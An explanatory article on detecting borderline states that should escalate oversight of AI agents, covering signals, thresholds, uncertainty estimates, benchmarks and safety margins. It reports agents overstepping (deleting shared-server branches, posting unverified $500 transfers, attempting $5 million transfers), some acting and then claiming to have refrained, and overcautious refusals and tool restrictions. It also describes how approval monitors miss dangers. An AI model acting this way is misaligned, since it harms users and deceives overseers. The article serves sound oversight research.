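# Detecting borderline states that should trigger closer oversight of AI agents

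## What a borderline state is and what escalation does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions or giving advice that others act on. Agents now edit code, answer mail, place orders and move robots. Each has an overseer, the person or system with authority to allow, restrict or override what the agent does. An agent would save little work if its overseer examined every action closely, but with no checks the overseer would discover mistakes only after they caused damage. Most oversight therefore stays at a low level until something calls for escalation, which is a move to closer oversight. The hard cases are borderline states, in which the available information doesn't clearly justify either allowing the agent to proceed or overriding it.

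Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a case from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to a program, and copies of it can exist both on the user's machine and on a server the team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

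Suppose the overseer can pause the agent just before that command runs. Allowing the command could be wrong, because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The pattern might also match a colleague's unfinished work. But overriding the command could be wrong too, because the user did ask for a clean-up, the clutter may well be on the server, and a refusal leaves the job undone. Users who tire of interruptions can also turn off every permission prompt in Claude Code. One short question, asking the user whether to delete only their own copies or the server's as well, would probably settle the matter.

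### Signals, triggers and their errors

Nobody can ask that question before every command, so there has to be a way to select the commands that warrant it. A signal is a number, computed from the agent, its action or its surroundings, that should rise with the need for oversight. A trigger is the rule that uses one or more signals to decide whether to escalate, and the threshold is the signal value at which the trigger changes the response. For the branch deletion, the signal might be a second model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the command goes beyond the request. If the trigger is "ask the user at 0.3 or above", the threshold is 0.3.

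A signal that is meant to be a probability is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the cases scored 10% turn out bad. A signal can sort cases well without being calibrated. For example, a signal that gave every bad action 0.02 and every harmless action 0.01 would separate them perfectly, but a threshold of 0.3 would never trigger.

The example used from here on is invented. A company's agents carry out 10,000 consequential actions a week. A careful reviewer with time to look at all of them would want to check 50, so the base rate, the share of all cases that need escalation, is 0.5%. Suppose a trigger escalates 40 of those 50 and 2% of the other 9,950.

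| | Needed a closer look | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger escalated | 40 | 199 (false alarms) | 239 |
| Trigger did not escalate | 10 (misses) | 9,751 | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of cases needing escalation that did not get it, here 10 of 50, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of cases not needing escalation that got it anyway, here 199 of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of escalations that were necessary, here 40 of 239, or about 17%. The reviewer therefore gets about five false alarms for every real case, even with a false positive rate of 2%, because cases that don't need escalation outnumber those that do by 199 to 1. If 5% of cases needed escalation, the same error rates would give a precision of 68%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here because a trigger that never fired would be right 99.5%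 of the time.

The table also depends on that careful reviewer's judgment, and real reviewers disagree. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios in which an agent proposes one action. Three computer-science students independently chose between acting, asking permission, requesting a missing fact and refusing. They all agreed on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and gave three different answers on the remaining seven. Three students are a small panel, but any error rate measured against labels like these partly reflects disagreement among reviewers, most of which probably occurs in borderline cases.

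### Why a state is borderline

Sometimes the agent may be mistaken. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that treats a resource as a test copy when other people are using it, or a branch as its own when it belongs to someone else. More information would resolve such a case, and the natural signal is a measure of the agent's uncertainty.

An agent can also be close to a limit even when it has its facts right, like a robot arm moving near a person or a purchasing agent that has spent most of its budget. The signal in these cases is the safety margin, the measured distance between the current state and the nearest violation of a stated constraint. An agent can use up its margin without any single step looking doubtful. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical "secretary agent" that handles a researcher's correspondence and occasionally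 forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who has asked about it. There is a decent reason for each forward, but after half a dozen, confidential work is circulating more widely than the researcher's own rules allow.

In other cases the facts are clear and no limit is near, but it is uncertain whether anyone authorised the action. Pochampally imagines a user who tells an agent to clear generated files out of the Downloads folder. Moving an automatically made thumbnail to the Trash fits that request well enough, since the user has 30 days to recover it, but permanently deleting it may not. Developers can try to cover this kind of doubt with a monitor's suspicion score, its rating of how likely or how serious a problem with an action is, but in the evidence so far such judgments err in both directions. In twelve of Pochampally's matched pairs, the action stayed the same while the instruction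 changed from requesting it to requesting something narrower. The students' votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in eight of the twelve narrower cases a majority still said to act. The ten language models in the study were far stricter, and the rate at which each chose to act fell by at least 78 percentage points. Anthropic reports the opposite error in the classifier that approves Claude Code's actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then accepted a loosely related remark from the user as consent.

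The distinction matters because a missing fact and missing permission call for different remedies. An agent that asks which of two files named final_report.pdf the user means needs a fact, but if it asks whether it may delete the file permanently, it needs permission, which further searching can't provide. The branch deletion probably involves both, since the agent may have misjudged which branches were dead and the user may never have meant to include those on the server.

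Uncertainty is how likely an action is to be wrong, while stakes are how much is lost if it is. If an agent has a 40% chance of having picked the wrong thumbnail, and recovering the right one from the Trash takes a minute, the expected loss is 24 seconds. If another agent is 99% sure it is allowed to delete a file, and the file is the only copy of a thesis that took 2,000 hours to write, the expected loss is 20 hours, assuming the 99% is well calibrated. A trigger based only on uncertainty would stop the first agent and let the second proceed.

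Pochampally tested whether agents reliably weigh stakes by themselves, using pairs of scenarios meant to differ only in how serious a mistake would be. Raising the stakes lowered the models' rate of acting by 0 to 65 points. The model at 0, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, also agreed with the students most often overall. These results are rough, because 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else, and dropping those pairs changed some models' results a lot (GPT-5.6 Sol's response to stakes shrank from 41.7 points to 12.0, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose to 100). Still, they give an overseer little reason to treat an agent's readiness to ask as a measure of what is at stake.

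### The range of responses

Once a trigger fires, the overseer has more to choose from than yes and no. In rough order of how much each takes out of the agent's hands, the responses are these:

1. Allow the action. Claude Code's auto mode, the system that Anthropic built to replace most permission prompts, lets file reads and edits inside the project folder through with no check by the classifier, on the ground that people can review edits later in the project's version history.
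2. Log it for later review. The action goes ahead and someone reads the record afterwards. This suits actions that can be undone, and patterns that only show up over many actions. It does nothing for a branch that the agent has already deleted.
3. Ask a question. The wording counts: when Pochampally answered agents' questions with a fixed "yes, go ahead", the agents carried out the action after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but after only a third of the questions about timing.
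4. Narrow the agent's tools, or the topics on which it may advise. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that vets the tools an agent wants to use, has a "restricted admit" verdict between admitting a tool and rejecting it. An agent that advises patients might, in the same spirit, go on explaining what a medicine does while losing permission to suggest a dose.
5. Send the action to a second reviewer, who may be a person or a slower and more careful model.
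6. Pause the agent until someone has looked.
7. Override it: refuse the action, reverse it, or take over the task.

Everything between the first item and the last is a middle response. The list is ordered by degree of control, which only loosely tracks safety. A pause that is harmless for a coding agent, for example, could be the most dangerous response on the list for a robot holding something heavy. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes runtime controls for agents that act in the physical world. Before an action starts, the system can allow, modify, deny or escalate it. Once the action is under way, the system can let it continue, pause it, stop it, roll it back or hand over to a person. The paper notes that physical tasks often cannot pause safely unless the system preserves their state, and that a needless restriction may leave a robot frozen halfway through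 a job.

### How the response sets the errors a trigger can afford

The acceptable rate of false alarms for a trigger depends on what happens after each one. Anthropic's auto mode illustrates this because it runs two checks in sequence, with different consequences. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to err towards blocking. Its false positive rate was 8.5% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and its false negative rate was 6.6% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A flag from this filter only makes the same model look at the action again and reason at length before deciding. After that second look, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and the false negative rate rose to 17%.

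Put those rates into the running example. The fast filter would catch about 47 of the 50 actions that matter and raise about 846 false alarms. If each flag took two minutes of a person's time, that would come to some 30 hours a week, most of a full-time job. As a reason to run a model a second time it is tolerable. The full pipeline would raise only about 40 false alarms, roughly one for each real catch, but would miss eight or nine of the 50. (The transfer is only illustrative. Anthropic's rates concern dangerous actions, a narrower class than actions a reviewer would want to check. And 17% of 52 is about nine actions, so a conventional 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.)

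Even a false positive rate of 0.4% would be too high if every block ended the session. Over a task of 200 tool calls, the chance of at least one false block is about 55% if errors are independent. Anthropic's system therefore returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the boundary, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry. The system stops the agent and calls in the user only after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine that checks an agent's tool calls against rules written for the current task, also returns refusals to the agent. The stated reason is that sending them to the user shifts the burden of enforcement onto a human.

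The tolerable miss rate also depends on what the trigger replaces. Anthropic says its 17% miss rate is a large improvement for a user who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for one who read each command with care. Few users may be that careful. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts and says people stop paying attention to what they approve. The 93% alone does not prove inattention, since a perfectly attentive user would accept 99.5% at the base rate in the running example.

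### Two responses or several

A middle response, such as asking a question or requesting a retry, lets the overseer set a lower threshold and catch more of the cases that matter, because a false alarm then leads to only one question or one retry. If the overseer can only "allow" or "override", each false alarm blocks legitimate work, so the overseer gradually raises the threshold to spare the users and misses more cases. Both extreme answers are also guesses in a borderline state. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) objects on this ground to monitors that label actions only safe or unsafe, and presents one that answers "execute", "ask" or "refuse".

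However, each added response adds a boundary to get wrong. People find the finer distinctions harder. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Pochampally's students scored 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.437 on which of the four responses it should choose. Models have similar trouble. Nine of the ten frontier models that Chen and colleagues tested did worst on "ask".

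The harm done by a middle response can also go uncounted. *ToolGuardian* reports results on eight harmless tools. When given the fullest evidence about each tool, one of its checkers rejected two and restricted the other six. The scoring counts a restriction as permission, so the false positive rate is two in eight. But none of the eight tools got through unhindered, and someone who needed the functions that the checker removed would put the rate at 100%. Restricting a harmless tool is a false alarm even when it does little harm, and a trigger that fires constantly because each firing seems harmless may end up restricting nearly everything.

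The more serious objection is that some cases need an immediate override, and asking a question first allows time for harm. If an agent has begun sending customer records to an unknown address, asking it to explain itself is the wrong response, and taking away one of its tools may leave it others that do the same job.

The middle response seems worth having when waiting is harmless and the overseer can answer the question. The branch deletion meets both conditions, since the old branches will still be there in an hour and the user knows what they meant. The first condition to check is whether waiting is harmless. If an action does more damage every minute it continues, a single boundary with a low threshold for stopping is probably better, with an apology when the stop was unnecessary.

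### What current guidance recommends

Government and company guidance has moved towards graded responses, with triggers defined in advance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, asks organisations to define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. The framework lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-set boundaries as occasions for approval. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework uses a "containment ladder" instead of a choice between allowing an agent to run and shutting it down. The ladder starts by limiting how fast the agent may call its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and uses a kill switch only in critical cases. According to OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, the agent asks for confirmation before consequential actions,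 requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk tasks. Microsoft has told the US standards agency NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should reach human reviewers, which treats stakes and uncertainty as separate grounds for escalation.

Baum and colleagues give the fullest argument for setting the triggers in advance. Their example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher. If she had to approve each one, the agent would be no use to her, and if she only checked the totals occasionally, harm could build up before she could see the pattern. They conclude that part of the oversight has to happen before the agent starts. The person in charge writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it where the rules don't cover a case, and the conditions under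 which it must hand back control. These conditions are the escalation triggers, and the paper lists four kinds: uncertainty thresholds, novelty conditions, high-stakes flags, and indicators that the agent's behavior is drifting over many actions. When a trigger fires, ordinary case-by-case oversight resumes on terms set in advance. Afterwards the person reviews what happened and revises the document.

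Two of Pochampally's results support writing the conditions down. Three models given explicit written policies chose correctly between acting and asking 97.3% to 100% of the time, far above any model's rate of agreement with the students on the ambiguous scenarios. When left to their own judgment, all ten models stopped to ask the user less often while carrying out a task with tools than while judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several respects, so the cause is unclear, but an overseer who relied on what that model said it would ask about would have been badly misled.

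The paper's own example shows a limit of triggers set in advance. The secretary agent declines meetings one at a time, each for a good reason, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who wanted supervision. The researcher had never written down that students come first, and she realizes she holds this view only when she reads the week's record and objects to the pattern. A drift indicator could have caught it only if someone had thought to count refusals by type of correspondent. Baum and colleagues accept that the document will always be incomplete, so they build revision into the scheme, and they would defer deploying a high-risk agent that nobody can oversee in this way. Their account is philosophical, and they don't test any triggers or specify how to measure an agent's uncertainty or where to set a threshold for it.

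## Estimating how uncertain the agent is

Developers have five main ways to compute an uncertainty score that they can compare against a threshold, for an agent built on a language model. Most of these methods come from question answering, where the model gives a single answer that can be marked right or wrong, so they need some adapting for an agent that takes many steps. The example is again the branch deletion, at the point where the agent is about to write its command.

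### Five ways to compute an estimate

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole command, P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This product shrinks as the command gets longer, even if the model is equally certain of each token. Twelve tokens at 0.95 each give 0.54, and forty give 0.13. Developers therefore often use the geometric mean, P^(1/n), which is 0.95 in both cases, or the lowest single probability, which marks the point where the model came closest to writing something else. All three measures mix uncertainty about what to do with uncertainty about how to phrase it. If a command can be written in two equivalent ways, its score can be low only because the probability is split between them.

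The easiest method to set up is asking the agent how confident it is. The prompt tells the model to write a number from 0 to 100 beside its action, and the estimate is that number divided by 100. The number is just more generated text and may carry no information. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), a small untrained agent was set to give its most likely output on 64 tasks, and it reported a confidence of exactly 50 at the first step of every task. Asking may also slightly reduce the agent's performance. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), mean task success fell from 28.6% to 27.8% and then 27.0% as the prompts asked agents for more elaborate accounts of their uncertainty, though differences that small could have other causes.

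Repeated sampling estimates uncertainty from what the model would do instead of what it reports. The system samples the next action several times from the same point, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and doesn't execute any of the samples. It then groups them by meaning. The simplest score is the share of samples in the largest group. Semantic entropy is a fuller score that accounts for every group by computing H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of samples in group k. For written answers, a second model usually groups the samples by checking whether each answer implies the other. For actions, a better test is whether two commands would leave the files, accounts or machines in the same state.

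Suppose ten samples of the next command fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. Six delete the matching branches from the shared server, three delete only the user's own copies, and one lists the branches again with the date of their last change. Then

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90.

With ten samples, the score ranges from 0, when all agree, to ln 10 ≈ 2.30, when all differ. Without the grouping, ten differently worded commands would score 2.30 even if they all did the same thing.

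Now suppose all ten samples delete the branches from the server. The entropy is 0, the lowest possible, but the user may have meant only their own copies. A model that misreads the request will probably misread it the same way in all ten samples. Entropy measures how consistently the model would choose, and consistency is evidence of correctness only when wrong choices tend to vary. Ten is also a small number of samples. An alternative that the model would pick 10% of the time has a 35% chance of not appearing in any of them.

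Different models may make different mistakes, so another estimate compares several of them. Each model assigns probabilities to the groups of actions. The models' disagreement, D, is the entropy of their averaged probabilities minus the average of their separate entropies, or D = H(average of pₘ) − average of H(pₘ). If two models are certain the command should go to the server and a third is certain it should not, each model has an entropy of 0 and the averaged probabilities have an entropy of 0.64, so D is 0.64. If each model is instead split two to one in favor of sending it, the averaged probabilities still have an entropy of 0.64, but so does each model, and D is 0 because the models agree on how uncertain the choice is.

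The remaining method uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. Developers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the task will succeed. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built one for coding agents. They took the final layer's activations at the end of each action, excluding the action that submits the work, and averaged them over the run. They then standardised these averages, reduced them to the 64 directions along which runs varied most, and fitted a logistic regression that gives each run a score, ĉ = 1/(1 + e^−(w·u + b)), where u is the run's 64 numbers, and w and b are weights learned from runs with known outcomes. Finally, they adjusted the scores to match observed frequencies of success.

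| Estimate | Extra cost per action | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities, which some providers withhold |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens, more if the model reasons first | Text only |
| Agreement among k samples | k − 1 further generations, plus the grouping (45 pairs to compare for ten samples) | Text, and the ability to resample from the same point |
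| Disagreement among M models | M − 1 further models to run, plus the grouping | Text from every model; probabilities or several samples each for the full formula |
| Probe on activations | Almost none in use, but training it takes labelled runs | The model's internals |

In the running example, ten samples for each of 10,000 actions would mean 100,000 generations a week. An overseer might reasonably reserve sampling for actions already flagged by an estimate that requires less compute.

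### How well the estimates sort right from wrong

Researchers usually report two measures, AUROC and expected calibration error. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. To compute expected calibration error, researchers group cases by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Confidence estimates can be well calibrated and still be useless for telling successes from failures. On Python tasks with one of the models that Mammen and colleagues tested, adjusted token probabilities had a nearly perfect calibration error of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.520, about as good as assigning every task the average success rate.

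No method of estimating uncertainty is best for every task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, withheld the least confident answers to factual questions and counted how many of those answers were wrong. Averaged over three models and three question sets, the share was 59% when they used token probability and 85% when they used semantic entropy. Semantic entropy had no such advantage on mathematics. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, scored estimates for a model with 4 billion parameters by macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to spotting the problems a model can solve and those it can't. The lowest token probability from a single answer scored 0.76, agreement among five answers 0.78, and semantic entropy 0.75. Perhaps semantic entropy's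 grouping of answers by meaning adds little when the answer is one number. An overseer with access to token probabilities should probably try those before sampling multiple answers.

Yang and colleagues mainly study whether training can teach a model to make this judgment before it attempts an answer. The model reads a question and chooses between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. To make the training labels, the researchers had each model try every question five times. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the correct label, with or without a written rationale. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own rationale and receives +1 for the right decision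 and −1 for the wrong one.

Across six models, reinforcement learning raised macro F1 from 0.49–0.74 to 0.75–0.89 on mathematics and from 0.42–0.55 to 0.57–0.69 on science. On average, the models kept all of their problem-solving ability. Fine-tuning on bare labels left only 34% of the original ability in mathematics and 20% in science, so the model was learning to predict how well it had performed before fine-tuning. Adding rationales reduced the loss, but a model could still misjudge which problems it could solve. One fine-tuned model chose to solve 82.4% of problems and could solve 81.8%, yet only 79.0% of its decisions were right, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. The version trained with reinforcement learning got 87.8% right.

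The trained judgment used about 151 tokens per question, and at 0.80 it only slightly beat five-answer agreement. The label is a bigger concern, because "solvable" can describe a problem the model usually gets wrong. If a model solves a problem on 30% of attempts, at least one of five attempts will be right 83% of the time. That may be acceptable when a wrong answer does no harm, but an agent usually gets only one attempt at an action like deleting a branch.

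### What changes when the model acts

An agent may have many equally good next steps, whereas a question often has one right answer. The agent's samples might split evenly between reading one file first and reading another, which gives high entropy but poses no risk. Hathidara argues that the correctness of a single step is therefore ill-defined, and that only the final outcome can serve as the label. Grouping actions by their consequences helps a little, but escalating on entropy alone will still send the overseer many questions about the order of harmless steps.

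Early errors also carry forward. If each of twenty independent steps has a 98% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 67%. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that one failed step often invalidates a whole run, however confident the agent was in the others. But steps are rarely independent. An agent that opens the wrong project at its second step can then be highly confident in every command it runs there, and each command can be correct in itself. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore aims to measure the uncertainty of the full sequence of actions, and criticises most existing work for measuring only the final answer's uncertainty.

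An agent can also be certain how to do something it has no authority to do. For example, it may have the password and the right command to delete a file, and be correct that the deletion will succeed. Every estimate above would then show low uncertainty, because each measures in some form how likely the action is to work or how likely the model is to choose it again.

### Confidence over a whole task

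Untrained agents are badly overconfident about whole tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task, and some predicted 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, 2026). Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards with more information, though the difference was not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* reports the same bias in GPT-5.1, with calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.66 across five benchmarks.

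Hathidara's study is the most informative attempt to fix this by training. A model with 7 billion parameters played ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and with each action it gave the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. The training procedure ran six attempts at each task and labelled every step with the outcome Y of its attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each stated confidence c then earned a reward of 1 − (c − Y)². If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, so neither bluffing nor excessive modesty pays. (The four versions of the training also included a small term that spread the confidences out.)

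Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the gain came from the agent learning that success was rare. Counted over steps, the success rate was 5.7%, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its confidence improved less at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the most confident tenth of those early steps, the share from attempts that went on to succeed rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, compared with a 20% success rate across all attempts.

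Hathidara then separated the ability to recognise hard tasks from the ability to recognise when an attempt at a given task is going wrong, which the overall figures combine. In ALFWorld, the measured gain was in recognising hard tasks. When he compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC stayed at about 0.6, with no reliable improvement. In a second game, TextWorld, he did find an improvement early in each attempt, but it disappeared over the full episode. An overseer could use such a score to decide at the outset which tasks to give to someone else, but it offers little help in deciding when to interrupt. Over all steps, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure at least as well as the trained confidence did. These results come from a small model that mostly failed, with one training run per version.

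Probes did better in the study by Mammen and colleagues, which tested three open-weight models on shell, database and Python tasks. The action probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, against 0.45 to 0.70 for token probability. It gave the best estimate in eight of the nine model-task combinations, ahead of a method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) that tracks token probabilities through the run. However, the probe averages over actions from the entire run, so these scores measure how well it grades finished runs of at most ten turns. A trigger that stops a bad command partway through a run needs a score based only on the steps so far, which is harder.

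### Uncertainty that more information would remove

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more information would remove it and aleatoric if it would remain. The distinction matters for escalation because a question is only worth asking if the answer could change the decision. The agent can look up whether a branch has had any changes this year, and the user can explain what they meant by "old branches". But there may be no way to know yet whether a colleague will want one of those branches next month, so it is sensible to weigh the stakes or keep a backup.

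The disagreement formula is a common way to separate the two. It assumes that models disagree when they lack knowledge and are similarly unsure when the outcome is truly open. This can go badly wrong for agents, because the formula treats the models' information as fixed, while an agent can gather more. If three models all give the same two-to-one odds because the request is vague, D is 0 and the formula classifies the uncertainty as irreducible, although one short question to the user would resolve it.

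A more direct test is to gather some information and compute the estimate again. Suppose the agent in the branch example reads the dates of the last changes, which is harmless, and the groups move from 6, 3 and 1 to 7 and 3. Entropy falls only from 0.90 to 0.61, so most of the uncertainty remains. An overseer who saw this would know that further searching was unlikely to help and that it was time to ask the user. If the user then answers that only their own copies should be removed, and all ten new samples comply, entropy falls to 0.

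### Whether agents hold back without a trigger

These methods would be less necessary if agents reliably stopped when they should. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other differs by a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools, which gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask. There are eight types of change, three of which become apparent only after the agent has started work.

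| Reason to hold back | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record" to an address, with no patient named |
| Ambiguous request | "Clean up my Gmail", which could mean archive, delete or unsubscribe |
| Conflicting constraints | Book a flight out of Paris on the day the user travels there |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary details to the company's Slack channel |
| Inadequate tools | Send a Slack message with only email tools |
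| Tool failure | A necessary step always returns an error |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm |
| Risk found on the way | Files in a temporary folder carry the label "CRITICAL, DO NOT DELETE" |

To pass a task that calls for holding back, an agent must avoid the critical action and say that it is refusing or needs clarification. A program checks the record of actions, and a language model judges the final message. About half the tasks ask only for a report and are judged on the message alone. The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent passes both tasks, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

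Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 59.5% of pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models did the right thing on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should not. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gap, at 91.7% and 43.6%, and only Opus 4.7 was better at holding back than at acting. Skill at the work didn't help, since a model that completed the sound version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back on the altered one. Models were also no more likely to refuse a task that would change something than one that only called for a report.

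The agent went ahead in 22.3% of the runs in which it should have held back. In 19.7% of the runs it delivered the result as if nothing were wrong, and in the other 2.6% it acted and then claimed to have refrained. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 posted $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

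A further 17.8% of runs fell in between, with the agent taking no critical action but never saying it was holding back. This implicit abstention is the benchmark's closest category to partial abstention, and giving it partial credit barely changed the ranking. It does no direct damage, but it doesn't alert the overseer that anything needs attention. The scoring has no category for a deliberate middle response. An agent that carried out the undisputed half of a request and asked about the rest would fail if the first half included any critical action, even though the user might have wanted exactly that.

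In 74% of the failures where the problem came to light during the work, the agent had already seen the evidence and carried on, so looking further would not have helped. In 16 pairs of tasks, nearly every model completed the sound version, but at most one of the 17 correctly held back on the altered version. Comparing models to estimate uncertainty would have given little warning in those cases, because nearly all of them failed on the same tasks.

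The benchmark has weaknesses. Language models generated the tasks, and three human annotators each approved at least 94% of a sample, but some labels are debatable. The Paris example is labeled logically impossible, even though people do fly in and out of a city on the same day. Each model ran each task only once, so the main score has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and the newest models tested date from spring 2026. Still, a shortfall this large and widespread is a good reason not to leave the decision to hold back entirely to the agent's untrained judgment.

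### Training an agent to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when training can make that judgment trustworthy. It leaves the original agent unchanged and adds a layer that decides, each time the agent proposes an action, whether to proceed or ask. The human simultaneously decides whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

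Their central guarantee is that if the agent benefits from switching from asking to proceeding in some state, the switch can't make the human worse off. This rests on two conditions. The first is that the game is a Markov potential game, which means there is a single function Φ such that whenever one player alone changes its behaviour, its expected total reward changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Each player's expected reward is then Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the other player's behaviour. The agent's switch doesn't change its own remainder, so if the agent gains, Φ must have risen. The human's reward changes by the same rise in Φ plus any change in the human's remainder. The second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the agent asks less, so the human's total reward can't fall either.

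The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players an identical reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and for overseeing. The guarantee is then almost trivial, since whatever benefits one player benefits the other. With this shared reward, Overman and Bayati also prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight further by changing its own policy while staying safe. If the players' rewards differ by private amounts of up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to this one's. At γ = 0.99 that is 400κ, which is a weak guarantee. The ask-burden assumption can also fail, for instance if the overseer learns what the agent is doing by answering its questions.

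In the more realistic of two experiments, the researchers built 144 scenarios from simulated tool-use tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, and trained an agent on 114 of them. On the other 30, the agent asked the human in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. At those rates, the agent in the running example would ask about nearly 50 risky states and about 388 safe ones a week. However, a second language model played the human, and the scenarios specified in advance which states were risky and set penalties accordingly. The result shows that an agent can learn to ask about dangers its designers have already identified.

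The game also forbids the human to override an agent that proceeds. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to model settings where forced intervention is impractical and safety depends on the agent's willingness to defer. When the agent mistakes a dangerous state for a safe one, it proceeds without asking, and the overseer can't stop it.

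## Measuring the distance to a safety constraint

An agent that mistakes a dangerous state for a safe one may show no uncertainty, so an overseer also needs a signal that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. If someone has written down a limit, the overseer can measure how close the agent is to it. Overseers usually do this by expressing the constraint as a function h of the state s, where s is whatever a monitor can observe, such as positions, speeds or account balances. The function is at least zero when the state is safe and negative when it violates the constraint, so its value is the safety margin. For an agent with a $1,000 spending cap, h is $1,000 minus the amount spent. For a robot arm that must stay half a metre from people, h is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 m.

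### Three measures of distance

The current margin, h(s), is the simplest measure, but it ignores how fast the margin is shrinking. Two vehicles each 32 m from a wall have the same margin, even if one, traveling toward it at 2 m/s, would hit it in 16 seconds and the other, at 10 m/s, in 3.2 seconds.

The time to violation accounts for speed by dividing the margin by the rate at which it shrinks. For an agent that acts in steps, this is the number of steps left. An agent with $200 left that usually spends $10 per action has 20 actions left at that rate, but only five if each action can cost up to $40. A cautious overseer would use the fastest possible rate. Counting steps also lets an overseer compare constraints with different units, such as a limit on dollars spent and a limit on accounts changed.

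The remaining measure is the predicted probability of a violation within T steps, P(h(sₜ) < 0 for some t ≤ T). It requires a model of how the agent behaves, and it means little unless T is stated, because small risks at each step add up over a long task.

### When a violation becomes unavoidable

A state can satisfy the constraint even when it is too late to avoid breaking it. A vehicle 5 m from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s has a positive margin, but ordinary brakes can't stop it in time. Reachability analysis finds such states by working backwards from the violation.

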